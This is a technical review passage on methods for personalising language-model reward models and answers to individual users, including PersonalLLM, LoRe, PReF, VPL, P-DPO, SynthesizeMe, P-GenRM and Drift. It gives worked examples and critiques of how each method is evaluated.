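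Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 users who were in the training data and 1,000 who were not. With α at 0.001, it correctly predicted 93.8% of choices, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. Two personalised methods that combine information about users in other ways scored about the same as the pooled model. We would expect this if the simulation favoured methods that share its form.

LoRe also beat the pooled model on data from real people, so its match with the simulation can't be the only reason for its success. On PRISM, Bose and colleagues report 71.0% for LoRe and 62.5% for the pooled model, a slightly larger gain than in the simulation. On human judgements of Reddit summaries, with 150 training examples per person, LoRe scored 66.5% and the pooled model 63.7%. The weighted sum therefore seems to capture something about real preferences.

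Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* that a weighted sum of general features can capture an individual's preferences, even when the person couldn't name those features. This form is flexible because each feature can be any function of the prompt and the answer. With as many features as people, everyone could have their own feature and the formula would fit any population.

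PersonalLLM uses ten features, but nobody knows how few would be enough for a real population. The weights also stay the same for every prompt. If a person wants warmth when discussing a bereavement and bluntness when discussing their code, the weights can reproduce that person's choices only if one of the shared features already combines the two.

### What later studies did with it

Later researchers have mostly used PersonalLLM as Zollo and colleagues intended, to compare methods, but often with much lower values of α. Bose and colleagues used 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and called the resulting populations "very diverse", "moderately diverse" and "near uniform". *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three values to test another weighted-sum method, which also estimates its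 uncertainty about each user. *PAFO* (2026) simulates 100 users with 20 examples each and sets α to 0.001 to strengthen their biases.

The label "very diverse" is misleading. At an α of 0.001, at least 99% of the average user's weight falls on one reward model, so a population of 1,000 is roughly ten users copied 100 times each. Any two of the ten may disagree strongly, but there are fewer kinds of user than at higher values of α.

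This also makes testing a method on new users less demanding. In LoRe's test with α at 0.001, each of the 1,000 unseen users had about 100 near-copies in the training data. The method only had to recognise from nine examples which familiar type a new user belonged to, so it is unsurprising that its accuracy was almost the same for new users (93.3%) as for those it had trained on (94.3%).

The choice of answer pairs makes the test even easier. Bose and colleagues paired each user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring of the eight. Users tend to agree more about such extremes, which probably helps explain why a pooled model was right 86% of the time in a population described as very diverse. Comparing each user's first and second choices would be closer to the decision an assistant makes when it has several good answers.

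None of these studies checks the simulated users against people. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues note that researchers typically evaluate methods of this kind on simulated users, and they conclude that language-model simulators are not yet substitutes for real ones. But their simulators were GPT-4o given profiles of PRISM participants, so the conclusion may not apply to users built from reward models. Researchers could use PRISM's ratings to compare those users with real people too. They could score PRISM's answers with the ten reward models, find the weights that best fit half of a participant's ratings, and check how well those weights predict the other half.

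## Methods that fit parameters to a user's choices

PersonalLLM defines each user by ten weights, which fully describe that user's tastes. Real people have no such list, so a developer who wants to learn from their choices must first decide which parameters to fit. The methods below fit from two to billions of parameters per person. More parameters can describe a person's tastes in finer detail, but estimating them takes more choices, and most people will only make a few dozen.

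| What the developer trains | What the system keeps for each user | What happens with a new user |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward model | A whole model, or an add-on to one | Training starts from scratch on that user's choices |
| A learned embedding for each user | A few lists of numbers that go in front of the prompt | The user gets a generic embedding |
| A shared encoder | The user's choices, or the encoder's summary of them | The encoder summarises a few choices, with no training |
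| Shared reward components | A handful of weights | The developer fits only the weights |
| A model that adapts quickly | The user's choices, or a handful of weights | The model takes the choices as input, or a training step adjusts the weights |

### A separate reward model for each user

The most direct approach is to train a reward model on one user's choices alone. The developer gives a pretrained language model an output layer that produces a single score, then trains it on those choices like any other reward model. This does not assume that people resemble each other, and the choices can stay on the user's device. But a model with billions of parameters can memorise a few dozen choices without learning what they have in common.

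*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a reward model trained on a user's choices predicts that user's choices on new questions. It used eight simulated users, whose tastes combined three either-or preferences adapted from Personalized Soups. GPT-4o picked each user's favourite among four answers to each of 100 open-ended questions. After training on half the questions, a reward model built on the small model Phi-4-Mini picked the user's favourite 99.6% of the time on those questions but 72.0% on the test questions. Guessing would score 25%.

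FaST fits only 20 weights per user. GPT-4o first reads the whole questionnaire, without seeing anyone's choices, and proposes 20 features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A small language model scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each feature, and the user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores. With the same Phi-4-Mini model, FaST predicted users' choices correctly 80.6% of the time in training and 75.3% in testing. Fitting the weights for all eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while the full reward models took 50 minutes on a powerful graphics chip. With a Llama model of similar size, the two approaches tied at 71%, so the saving in computing time is clearer than the gain in accuracy. The simulation also suits FaST, because GPT-4o can easily name the three dimensions on which these users differ.

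The saving applies only to the reward model, because Thonet and colleagues still fine-tune a language model for each user to write the answers. According to a language-model judge, these answers beat an untailored model's in 77% of comparisons, averaged over these users and ten fantasy characters. Ordinary DPO on each user's choices, with no reward model, reached 75%.

One of the fantasy characters, an aggressive half-orc called Grog, shows why learning features can be useful. GPT-4o wrote all the actions that Grog could choose from, and even his favourites were rather too civil for him, scoring 2.9 out of 5 for fit with his character. The model that FaST trained for Grog wrote new actions that scored 3.3, because it had learned which features he preferred and could express them more strongly than any of the options did.

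Without such features, a developer needs far more data. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a reward model trained on one simulated user's choices alone needed over 500 comparisons to reach full performance. PRISM has about 46 ratings per participant, so the remaining methods all use data from other users as well.

### A learned embedding for each user

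Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, keep one shared language model and give each user an embedding. A language model represents each token of its prompt as a list of numbers. Their method, P-RLHF, puts a few extra lists, specific to the user, in front of the prompt. Training finds the numbers in these lists that best explain the user's choices, while also adjusting the language model.

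In the basic version, each user's embedding is a sum:

user's embedding = generic embedding + personal offset

The generic part captures what users have in common. In a second version, each user's embedding is a weighted mixture of 10 or 100 shared embeddings, so the model can use one person's data to learn about others with similar tastes. If a user has written a self-description, the prompt includes that too.

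The training objective, P-DPO, adapts direct preference optimisation. Ordinary DPO calculates a margin for each preference pair, which is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. P-DPO calculates the margin twice, once with the user's own embedding and once with the generic one, and minimises

loss = −α × log σ(margin with the user's embedding) − (1 − α) × log σ(margin with the generic embedding)

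where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts a margin into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

The second term prepares the model for unknown users. It uses the same preference pairs with the user's identity removed, so the generic embedding learns roughly what a pooled model would. If α were 1, the generic embedding would not be trained to work without an offset, and if α were 0, P-DPO would learn no offsets and reduce to ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 in their simulated experiments.

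This solves the cold start problem only in that new users get sensible answers. Those who don't describe themselves in words all get the same model, and their first choices don't affect their answers until the developer trains an embedding on those choices.

The first experiment used ten simulated users judging summaries of Reddit posts. Seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The model trained with P-DPO wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the other three. Li and colleagues count this as a success, and mathematically it is one, because the best answer for someone who always prefers the shorter text has zero words. But no real person who likes brevity wants an empty reply. The extrapolation that helped Grog can also make a model's output far more extreme than anything its user would choose.

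The second experiment had six simulated users, each with one preference from Personalized Soups. GPT-4 picked P-DPO's answers over those of ordinary DPO about 91% of the time. It also picked them 70% of the time over answers from the original model when the prompt stated the user's preference, although P-DPO had to infer that preference from the user's choices.

For the third experiment, Li and colleagues trained on PRISM's real participants but had GPT-4o judge the new answers by role-playing each participant. When both models were also given the participant's written profile, P-DPO's win rate against ordinary DPO was 62% to 66%. This evidence is weaker than it seems because a tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models that tied 30% of the time would each score 65%. The evidence is also weaker because half of the 20 participants were new to the model. P-DPO had no personal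 embedding for them, so any advantage it had with them came from something else. PRISM-X later tested P-DPO on returning participants, who judged the answers themselves.

### Inferring tastes from a few choices

Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces the stored embedding with one that the system calculates when it needs it. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat a user's tastes as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that nobody observes but that affects the user's choices. The system estimates it in three steps:

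1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and answer into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder, which all users share, combines a few of the user's preference pairs into a summary. The summary is a probability distribution, with a best guess for each of several numbers and a measure of how uncertain that guess is.
3. The reward model receives a value drawn from this distribution along with a new answer, and scores the answer for that user.

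Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

how well the summary predicts the user's other choices − how far the summary is from a standard starting distribution

The first part rewards the encoder for extracting whatever distinguishes one user from another. The second part, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises it for recording more than it needs. For language models, Poddar and colleagues also had to show the encoder several different samples of each user's choices, so that it learned to recognise tastes from whichever choices were available.

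The method requires no additional training for a new user. In the language experiments, the user's context was a handful of past choices, which the researchers compare to answering two to eight questions from a known survey. Adding a few more choices produces a new summary.

All the users were simulated. In the simplest test, two of them ranked four kinds of pet, agreeing on the best and worst but not on the middle two. A pooled model predicted 95% of all choices but only 63% of those on which the two users disagreed, while VPL got every choice right. A harder test used existing scores for the quality of answers, with one user who cared about helpfulness and another who cared about honesty. With the small model GPT-2, VPL predicted 75% of their choices and pooling predicted 50%. With four such users, VPL fell to 61% and pooling rose to 53%.

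The pooled model scored 50% because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the users agreed, whereas real users agree about a good deal. VPL also only had to identify which of two known types each user belonged to, and real users don't fall into two types.

The penalty can also be too strong. Lee and colleagues note that with sparse feedback VPL can suffer from posterior collapse, in which the encoder produces nearly the same summary for every user and the reward model stops using it. VPL then behaves like a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices.

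### Shared components with personal weights

Two methods from 2025, PReF and LoRe, give each user a short list of weights on shared reward components. As in PersonalLLM, the user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its component scores, but here the components are learned from many people's choices instead of being supplied in advance. The idea comes from recommender systems, which have long predicted a person's ratings of thousands of films from a few underlying tastes. Unlike a film service's fixed catalogue, the set of answers a language model can write is practically unlimited, so LoRe makes each component a function that can score any text. In the simplest version, it freezes a pretrained reward model and replaces its single output with one output per component.

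Training fits the components and every user's weights together, using the same Bradley-Terry objective as an ordinary reward model. LoRe divides each user's contribution by the number of choices they made, so that the most active users don't dominate the components. For a new user, both methods freeze the components and fit only that user's weights.

#### One update by hand

Suppose there are two components and a new user's weights are (0, 0). The user compares two answers and chooses the one that scores 1 point higher on component 1 and 1 point lower on component 2, so the chosen-minus-rejected difference is (1, −1).

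Before the update, the reward gap is 0 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 0, so the predicted chance of this choice is 50%. The standard update moves the weights in the direction of the difference, in proportion to how surprising the choice was:

new weights = old weights + step size × (1 − predicted chance) × difference

With a step size of 1, this gives (0, 0) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5). The gap for the same pair is now 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1, which raises the predicted chance of the same choice to 73%.

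If the user makes the same choice again, the surprise is only 27%, the weights move to about (0.77, −0.77), and the prediction becomes 82%. If the user picks the other answer the second time, the weights move past zero to about (−0.23, 0.23), so the latest choice outweighs the first. PReF avoids this by refitting the weights to all the user's choices so far after each question, which would return them to (0, 0) here.

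PReF also adds a penalty for large weights. Without it, the weights for a user who always chose consistently would grow without limit, since a larger gap always makes the recorded choices more probable. While PReF is learning the components, the penalty also keeps the scales of the components and weights within a reasonable range. The data can't determine either scale, because doubling a component and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction.

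#### People with opposite tastes

LoRe doesn't allow the weights in this example. Like PersonalLLM, it requires non-negative weights that add up to 1, whereas PReF lets them be negative.

PReF allows negative weights and LoRe does not, which matters when users want opposite things. If one component gives higher scores to longer answers, PReF can fit a user who likes long answers with a positive weight and a user who likes short ones with a negative weight. In LoRe, the lowest possible weight is zero, which means indifference to length, so it has to learn another component that rewards brevity to fit the second user.

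LoRe cannot represent some users' preferences. Suppose the first of two answers scores 1 point higher on the first component and half a point higher on the second. For any weights LoRe allows, the reward gap is between 0.5 and 1, so every user has a 62% to 73% chance of choosing the first answer. In PReF, a user with weights of (−1, 0) would have only a 27% chance of choosing it.

The restriction does help when data are scarce. If every component rewards accuracy, a few odd choices can't make LoRe favor false answers for a user, as they could if negative weights were allowed.

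The accuracies that Bose and colleagues published for LoRe are unreliable, because a later study found a data-processing error in their evaluation.

PReF has a different problem with real data. It works best when many people judge the same pair of answers, because any disagreement must then come from differences between the people. PRISM's participants each wrote their own prompts, so they almost never judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play PRISM participants, with 50 simulated users judging each pair. Their PRISM results concern these simulated users. Answers written with PReF after five choices beat untailored answers 77% of the time, compared with 62% for answers that followed the instructions participants had written for their ideal assistant. A language model judged both comparisons.

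### Choosing what to ask a new user

Five or ten choices are enough only if they are informative. For each question, PReF picks the pair of responses whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain, meaning that it varies most across the weights reasonably consistent with the user's choices so far.

After the first choice in the example above, the weights are (0.5, −0.5). The table compares three possible next questions, with the penalty strength set to 0.1. The last column shows PReF's uncertainty measure, leaving out a constant that is the same for all three questions.

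| Difference between the two answers | Predicted chance of choosing the first | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 73% | 2.0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 50% | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 50% | 4.5 |

The first question mostly repeats the one the user has already answered. The second would reveal very little because its two answers are so similar, even though the user is predicted to be equally likely to choose either. The third is best because one answer is much better on both components, and nothing so far indicates whether this user likes the two components overall.

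The uncertainty measure comes from a matrix that adds up the evidence collected in each direction:

H = β × identity matrix + sum over past questions of p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

uncertainty of a new question = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

Here d is the difference between the two answers, p is the predicted chance of a choice and β is the penalty strength. Each past question increases H in its own direction, which lowers the uncertainty of similar questions. PReF can also steer a language model to generate two answers that differ in the most uncertain direction.

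With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. VPL can choose questions similarly because its summary includes a measure of uncertainty. In simulated robot tasks, this halved the number of questions needed for the same performance. Poddar and colleagues only suggest that the method would transfer to language models.

FaST uses a fixed questionnaire instead. Everyone gets the same questions, fewer than 100, so the developer can write and score all the candidate answers in advance. On the eight simulated users, its accuracy held up with as few as 16 questions. A fixed list is simpler to run, but people with obvious tastes have to go through as many questions as people whose tastes are hard to infer. With either method, users have to compare answers before they get any benefit, and many may refuse.

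### PReF's test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues tried PReF on 28 volunteers, who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. A web app showed each volunteer 30 prompts, one at a time, with two answers to each. Volunteers picked the answer they preferred or chose neither, which counted as a tie.

PReF selected the first 15 comparisons and used them to learn each volunteer's weights. The other 15 used randomly chosen prompts and served as the test. The volunteers didn't know that the session had two parts, and no prompt appeared twice. The shared components came entirely from choices GPT-4o had made for 84 simulated users, each a combination of two traits, such as verbose and formal, or concise and humorous.

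Each test comparison paired GPT-4o's ordinary reply, limited to a short paragraph, with a personalised revision of it. The researchers couldn't retrain GPT-4o, so they had it revise the reply in many randomly chosen styles, and PReF picked the revision with the highest reward for that volunteer.

The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. The chart of individual results covers 25 participants, not 28. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

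This is better evidence than a language model's evaluation, because people judged answers written for them and the interval excludes 50%. But the comparison doesn't isolate personalisation. The winning answer had gone through an extra round of revision and selection, which may have improved it for everybody. The volunteers were also a narrow group, and if most of them liked, for example, confident and engaging prose, one revised style could have pleased nearly all of them. An other-user control or a revision chosen with the whole group's average weights would have separated these effects from personalisation.

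### Allowing for uncertainty about the user

Weights fitted to three choices look as definite as weights fitted to 300. Lee and colleagues address this with variational reward factorisation (VRF), which combines VPL's encoder with the shared components of PReF and LoRe.

The encoder converts each of the user's choices into a separate estimate of their tastes, with its own uncertainty. VRF then combines the estimates, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. Suppose one choice implies a value of 2 with a variance of 1, and another implies 0 with a variance of 4. The first gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 1.6 rather than the simple average of 1. Its variance is 0.8, lower than either, because it uses evidence from both choices.

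Each shared component also has a position and an uncertainty in the same space. The user's weight on a component depends on how close the user and the component are, and the weights add up to 1. Like LoRe, VRF can't use negative weights. A new user needs one pass through the encoder. Calculating the weights took 0.6 milliseconds per user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit them by repeated updates.

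VRF is also more cautious when the components disagree. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two components, and they favour the first answer by 3 points and the second by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing the first answer. VRF shrinks the gap according to the spread between the components:

predicted chance = σ(average gap / √(1 + π × variance / 8))

The variance here is 4, so the prediction falls to 65%. This seems sensible for a user whose tastes are unclear, but the prediction would fall just as far for someone who has shown over hundreds of choices that they care about both components, because the formula measures disagreement among the components, which isn't quite the same as uncertainty about the user.

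On PersonalLLM's simulated users, with α at 0.001, VRF correctly predicted 95.3% of choices, compared with 90.4% for a pooled model. On PRISM's real participants, the figures were 61.8% and 60.1%. VRF's predicted probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, with an average gap of 2.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, against 8.4 for the pooled model. An assistant could use these probabilities to decide when it has enough information about a user to personalise its responses.

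### Training a model to adapt

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Here each task is a user or a group of users.

Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced an early version called GPO. It adds a small preference model to an ordinary language model, and each round of training works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, such as people with a certain income.
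2. Split the group's recorded preferences at random into examples and targets. The number of examples varies from round to round.
3. Give the preference model the examples with their scores, and the targets without.
4. Adjust the model to make the group's real scores for the targets more probable.

GPO's preference model learns to predict a group's preferences from examples rather than learning any one group's views. The order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions, and it predicts each target separately. For a new group, the developer supplies some of the group's preferences as examples, and the model predicts the rest without further training. GPO resembles VPL but uses the examples directly instead of first compressing them into a summary.

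Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on real survey answers. It matched the opinions of 22 American demographic groups 7.1% better than the best alternative, and those of 14 countries 8.4% better. It also predicted individual respondents' answers best. But the answers were multiple choice, and most targets were group averages, which are much smoother than one person's choices. FSPO later applied the same idea to the language model that writes the answers.

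#### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines meta-learning with shared components in a method called Meta Reward Modeling (MRM). In the update worked by hand above, the new user started from weights of (0, 0), which represent no preference. MRM learns a better starting point.

The method has two loops. For each user, the inner loop starts from the shared starting weights and makes a single update using a tenth of that user's training choices. The outer loop measures how well the updated weights predict the user's other training choices, then adjusts the starting weights and the components so that the same single update would have predicted those choices better. If the learned starting weights are (0.8, 0.2), the model gives the choice in the earlier example a 65% chance before any update on the user's choices, and 79% after one update with a step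 size of 1.

MRM also gives more weight to the half of users it predicts less accurately. Its outer loop multiplies each user's error by a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the size of the error. Training only on the hardest-to-predict users lowered overall accuracy without helping those users.

The tests used the recorded choices of real people. With the same underlying reward model, MRM correctly predicted 64.9% of choices on PRISM, compared with 64.4% for the pooled baseline. On Reddit summaries, with 100 training examples per person, MRM predicted 68.8% and the baseline 67.8%. A newer underlying model raised MRM's accuracy to 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit summaries. Cai and colleagues note that most of the earlier personalised methods they tested barely improved on pooling.

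Even MRM's small gain may not come mainly from personalization. Cai and colleagues varied the number of components and found that two worked slightly better than one, while adding more made no noticeable difference. With one component, a user's weight only scales the same score, so everyone with a positive weight prefers the same answer, and the method is in effect a pooled model. If this version does nearly as well as the full method, most of the improvement over the baseline must come from better training of the shared part.

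MRM's accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM participants was 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Each participant has only a few test choices, so MRM would predict some participants badly by chance alone, and picking out the worst tenth afterwards selects for them. The low accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that these people have unusual tastes. MRM was still about two percentage points more accurate for this group than a version without meta-learning.

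### A ranker with no personal parameters

All these methods depend on users comparing answers. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) question whether that is necessary. They had a language model write many candidate answers for each user, then checked how closely each one matched what the user had written. The best candidate was often a good match, and the match became closer as the pool grew. General-purpose reward models mostly failed to identify the best candidates.

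Their solution is a small ranking model, with 1 to 30 million parameters, that all users share. The ranker scores each candidate using the activations the language model already computed from the prompt and the user's history while writing it. The training target is the overlap in wording between each candidate and the user's own text. No parameters are fitted to individual users, so the system needs only some history from a new user.

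On a task of explaining why a product suits someone, the ranker matched PReF, LoRe, VPL and other methods that had learned from labelled comparisons. Ma and colleagues tested this on only one dataset, and overlap with a person's own writing is a doubtful guide to which answer they would choose from an assistant, because someone who writes in hurried fragments may still want a reply in full sentences.

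## Methods and benchmarks that use a person's written history

Many methods, such as Ma and colleagues' ranker, fit no weights to the individual user and instead store information about that person as text. The text may be old messages, a short profile or examples of past choices, and the system puts some of it in the prompt. Users can read and correct this text, and developers can reuse it with a newer model. Fitted weights are harder to read and usually work only with the model they were trained with.

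### Retrieving what the user wrote before

A long-standing user may have written thousands of messages, which is too much text for every prompt. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *LaMP*, tested a system that selects a few of them:

1. It turns the user's current request into a search query.
2. It ranks the user's past items by shared words, similarity of meaning or date.
3. It adds the top items to the prompt.

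LaMP is a benchmark with seven tasks. In three, the model predicts a person's decision, such as which of two papers a researcher will cite or how many stars a reviewer will give. In the other four, it writes a headline, paper title, email subject line or reworded tweet as that person would, and is scored on how much its wording overlaps with what the person wrote. LaMP therefore measures how well a model predicts habits and imitates style.

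The results include a form of other-user control, because one baseline adds a random item from anybody's history. These are the scores of a small fine-tuned model, FlanT5-base, with at most one item in the prompt:

| Task | No history | Random item from anyone | Random item from the user | Most relevant item from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations (accuracy) | 51.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% | 68.8% |
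| Email subject lines (overlap) | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.586 |
| Headlines (overlap) | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.173 |
| Tweets (overlap) | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.524 |

Most of the gain on citations depended on having the right person's history. On subject lines, nearly half the gain came from a random item, presumably because any example shows the model what a subject line looks like. Almost all the rest came from finding a relevant email, perhaps one from the same thread.

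### SynthesizeMe: guessing why a user chose an answer

A profile summarizes the history instead of quoting it. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) imitated ChatGPT's memory in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* by having a language model write one to five insights about the user after each conversation and add them to a running list. Their own method, SynthesizeMe, draws hypotheses about the user from preference pairs and tests them before using them.

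It has to, because a single choice has many possible explanations. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, give the example of someone who asks what to eat and prefers "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". This person may want a vegetarian meal, an enthusiastic answer or a short one. SynthesizeMe often has only 5 to 15 pairs from which to work this out. It takes four steps:

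1. **Propose reasons.** A language model sees a prompt and two answers, but not the user's choice. It explains which answer the user might prefer and makes a prediction.
2. **Check them.** The system discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices, tests each surviving set of explanations on other choices by the same user, and keeps the set that predicts them best.
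3. **Write the persona.** The model summarises the surviving explanations and the choices behind them as a description of the user.
4. **Select examples.** The system repeats the first two steps with the persona in the prompt and keeps the most useful set of past choices, along with the reasoning about them.

The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a model that judges new answers for this user.

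The check in step 2 tests only predictions, so a wrong reason can survive if it leads to the right answer. For example, "likes enthusiasm" would correctly predict a vegetarian's pizza choice. Other choices may expose the mistake, but there are few of them. Suppose the system tests each set of explanations on three choices. A set that predicts no better than a coin flip has a one in eight chance of getting all three right. With ten such independent sets, the chance that at least one gets all three right is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

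Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the personas strongly matched what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI model. Of the personas written by Llama 3.3 70B, 56% matched the statement of the participant they described, and about 46% matched a random participant's. So the personas contain some individual information, but much of their content also fits other people. In a separate analysis of Chatbot Arena users, 93 personas fell into a cluster about analytical depth and 73 into one about accuracy and precision, while only eight were about humour.

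The examples may matter more than the persona. The largest Llama model predicted choices at least as well from examples alone as from examples and a persona together. However, users can read and correct the persona. The finished prompts also transfer between models, and even prompts from the small Llama 3.2 3B improved GPT-4o-mini's performance.

### Inferred and assigned personas

Unlike a demographic persona, an inferred persona is based on what someone chose, and need not mention their age or race. Balepur and colleagues prompted their models to infer needs, interests and personality and to avoid protected attributes. They also had the models describe who would prefer the rejected answer in each pair, which ordinary preference training treats as simply worse.

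GPT-4o judged that 91% of the personas written by Llama 3.1 405B described someone who would make the choice the persona was meant to explain. Three doctoral students found personas for rejected answers about as plausible as those for chosen answers, but expected them to fit fewer people. Balepur and colleagues then trained a small Llama model on both kinds of persona. Eight people wrote 144 personas of their own and judged that this model tailored its answers to them better than one trained with ordinary DPO.

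This is good evidence that the training helps a model follow a description, but it doesn't establish that the description is true of the person who made the original choice, since a persona can be a convincing explanation of a choice and still be wrong.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared several kinds of information about the same people. They had OpenAI's o3 model predict choices in a 15% sample of PRISM data:

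| Information about the participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The participant's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| A persona inferred by the model | 64.0% |
| The participant's stated requirements for answers | 64.2% |
| Inferred persona, stated requirements and rated priorities | 66.2% |

The inferred persona beat demographics by less than a point, which could be chance. Ryan and colleagues found that choice history did better by nearly four points with Llama 3.3 70B. Stated requirements did as well as the inferred persona, and combining the two did best, so developers still have reason to ask users what they want.

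### P-GenRM: new criteria for each question

SynthesizeMe writes one persona per user, but the same person may want a brief answer while driving and a more expressive one at home. P-GenRM, a reward model that writes out its reasoning before scoring, instead describes what the user probably wants in the situation each question presents. It bases this description on a sample of the user's past choices and any stated wishes, then turns it into weighted criteria.

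Suppose it gives a weight of 0.7 to opposing viewpoints and 0.3 to brevity. An answer that scores 8 for opposing viewpoints and 4 for brevity gets 6.8 overall, and one that scores 5 and 9 gets 6.2. If the user's next question calls for the opposite weights, the same scores give 5.2 and 7.8, so the second answer ranks higher.

The training has three stages. First, o3 writes evaluations of this kind, and the model learns to imitate the successful ones. Next, the model practises with limited history and no stated wishes, and reinforcement learning rewards it for

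0.5 × how well the evaluation covers the user's explicit preferences + 1 if the preferred answer gets the higher score

A language model scores the first part from 0 to 1. In the last stage, the pairs become harder and only the choice is rewarded. Before that stage, rewarding both parts gave 63.8% accuracy on PRISM, about one percentage point more than rewarding the choice alone.

Zhang and colleagues added user prototypes to help with people who have little history. They converted the model's descriptions of users' preferences into embeddings and grouped these into 50 clusters. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which further training adjusts so that it helps predict its members' choices. For a new question, the system finds the user's nearest prototype, picks the most similar people in that cluster, and evaluates the answers from their histories as well:

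final score = average score using the user's history + average score using similar users' histories

On PRISM, the number of evaluations affected accuracy as follows:

| Evaluations using the user's history | Evaluations using similar users' histories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 57.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from averaging repeated evaluations, which would smooth out errors in any judge. Sixteen evaluations for the user and eight for similar people did slightly better than 32 for the user alone, but the difference is within the margin of error. The clearer benefit is that the combination needs only 24 evaluations instead of 32. Increasing the number of similar people to sixteen made the predictions worse. The formula gives their average the same influence however many there are,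 so the extra people were probably less similar to the user.

### Drift: personalising each word as the model writes

*Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) steers a language model while it generates text. It represents a user as weights on attributes such as "concise", "emotional" or "technical", and needs no training. By contrast, a reward model can only score existing answers, and putting a persona in the prompt doesn't control how closely the model follows it.

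To measure how concise an answer is, Drift uses a small language model and two system prompts:

conciseness = log P(answer | "You are a concise AI assistant") − log P(answer | "You are an AI assistant")

A positive value means that the extra word made the answer more probable. For each of 41 attributes, Drift subtracts the rejected answer's value from the chosen answer's and adds up the differences over all the user's choices. It then scales the totals into weights whose squares add up to 1. For example, if the totals for "concise" and "emotional" are 3 and −4 and all the others are 0, the weights for these two are 0.6 and −0.8.

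A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Drift adjusts each score before that happens:

new score = large model's score + (1/β) × sum over attributes of weight × (small model's score with the attribute − small model's score without it)

Suppose the large model considers two tokens equally likely. The "concise" prompt favours the first by 1 point and the "emotional" prompt favours the second by 0.5. With β at 1, Drift gives the first token a lead of 0.6 × 1 + (−0.8) × (−0.5) = 1, which raises its probability to 73%. With β at 0.5, the lead doubles and the probability is 88%.

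A new choice only changes the totals, so Drift can update a user's weights immediately. But the squares of the weights always add up to 1, so Drift steers answers as strongly after one choice as after a hundred. It would also steer them as strongly for someone whose choices follow no pattern.

When GPT-4 simulated the users, Drift predicted their choices better from 50 examples than an ordinary reward model did from 500. It also predicted the choices of six PRISM participants better than ordinary reward models did. These six were chosen because each had more than 50 preference pairs. Kim and colleagues had only the simulated users, not the PRISM participants, judge written answers. After each method had learned from 100 choices, Drift's answers won 61% to 63% of comparisons with the untailored model's, and DPO's won 51% to 53%.

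### LaMP-QA: needs the model can't see

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) is a benchmark built from posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each post has a short title, phrased as a question, and a longer description of what the person needs. The model receives the title and the person's earlier posts (over 100 on average), but not the description.

Gemini 1.5 Pro removed factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, then turned the description of each remaining question into a list of about five needs. Human raters checked the lists for 100 questions and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5. A language model scores each answer by giving it between 0 and 2 points for each need (*Pathways of Thoughts*, 2025).

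Using a person's own posts raised scores by up to 39% compared with using no history, and by up to 62% compared with using somebody else's posts. If both figures come from the same model, using somebody else's posts lowered scores by about 14% compared with using no history. The 39% is therefore the better estimate of what a user gains.

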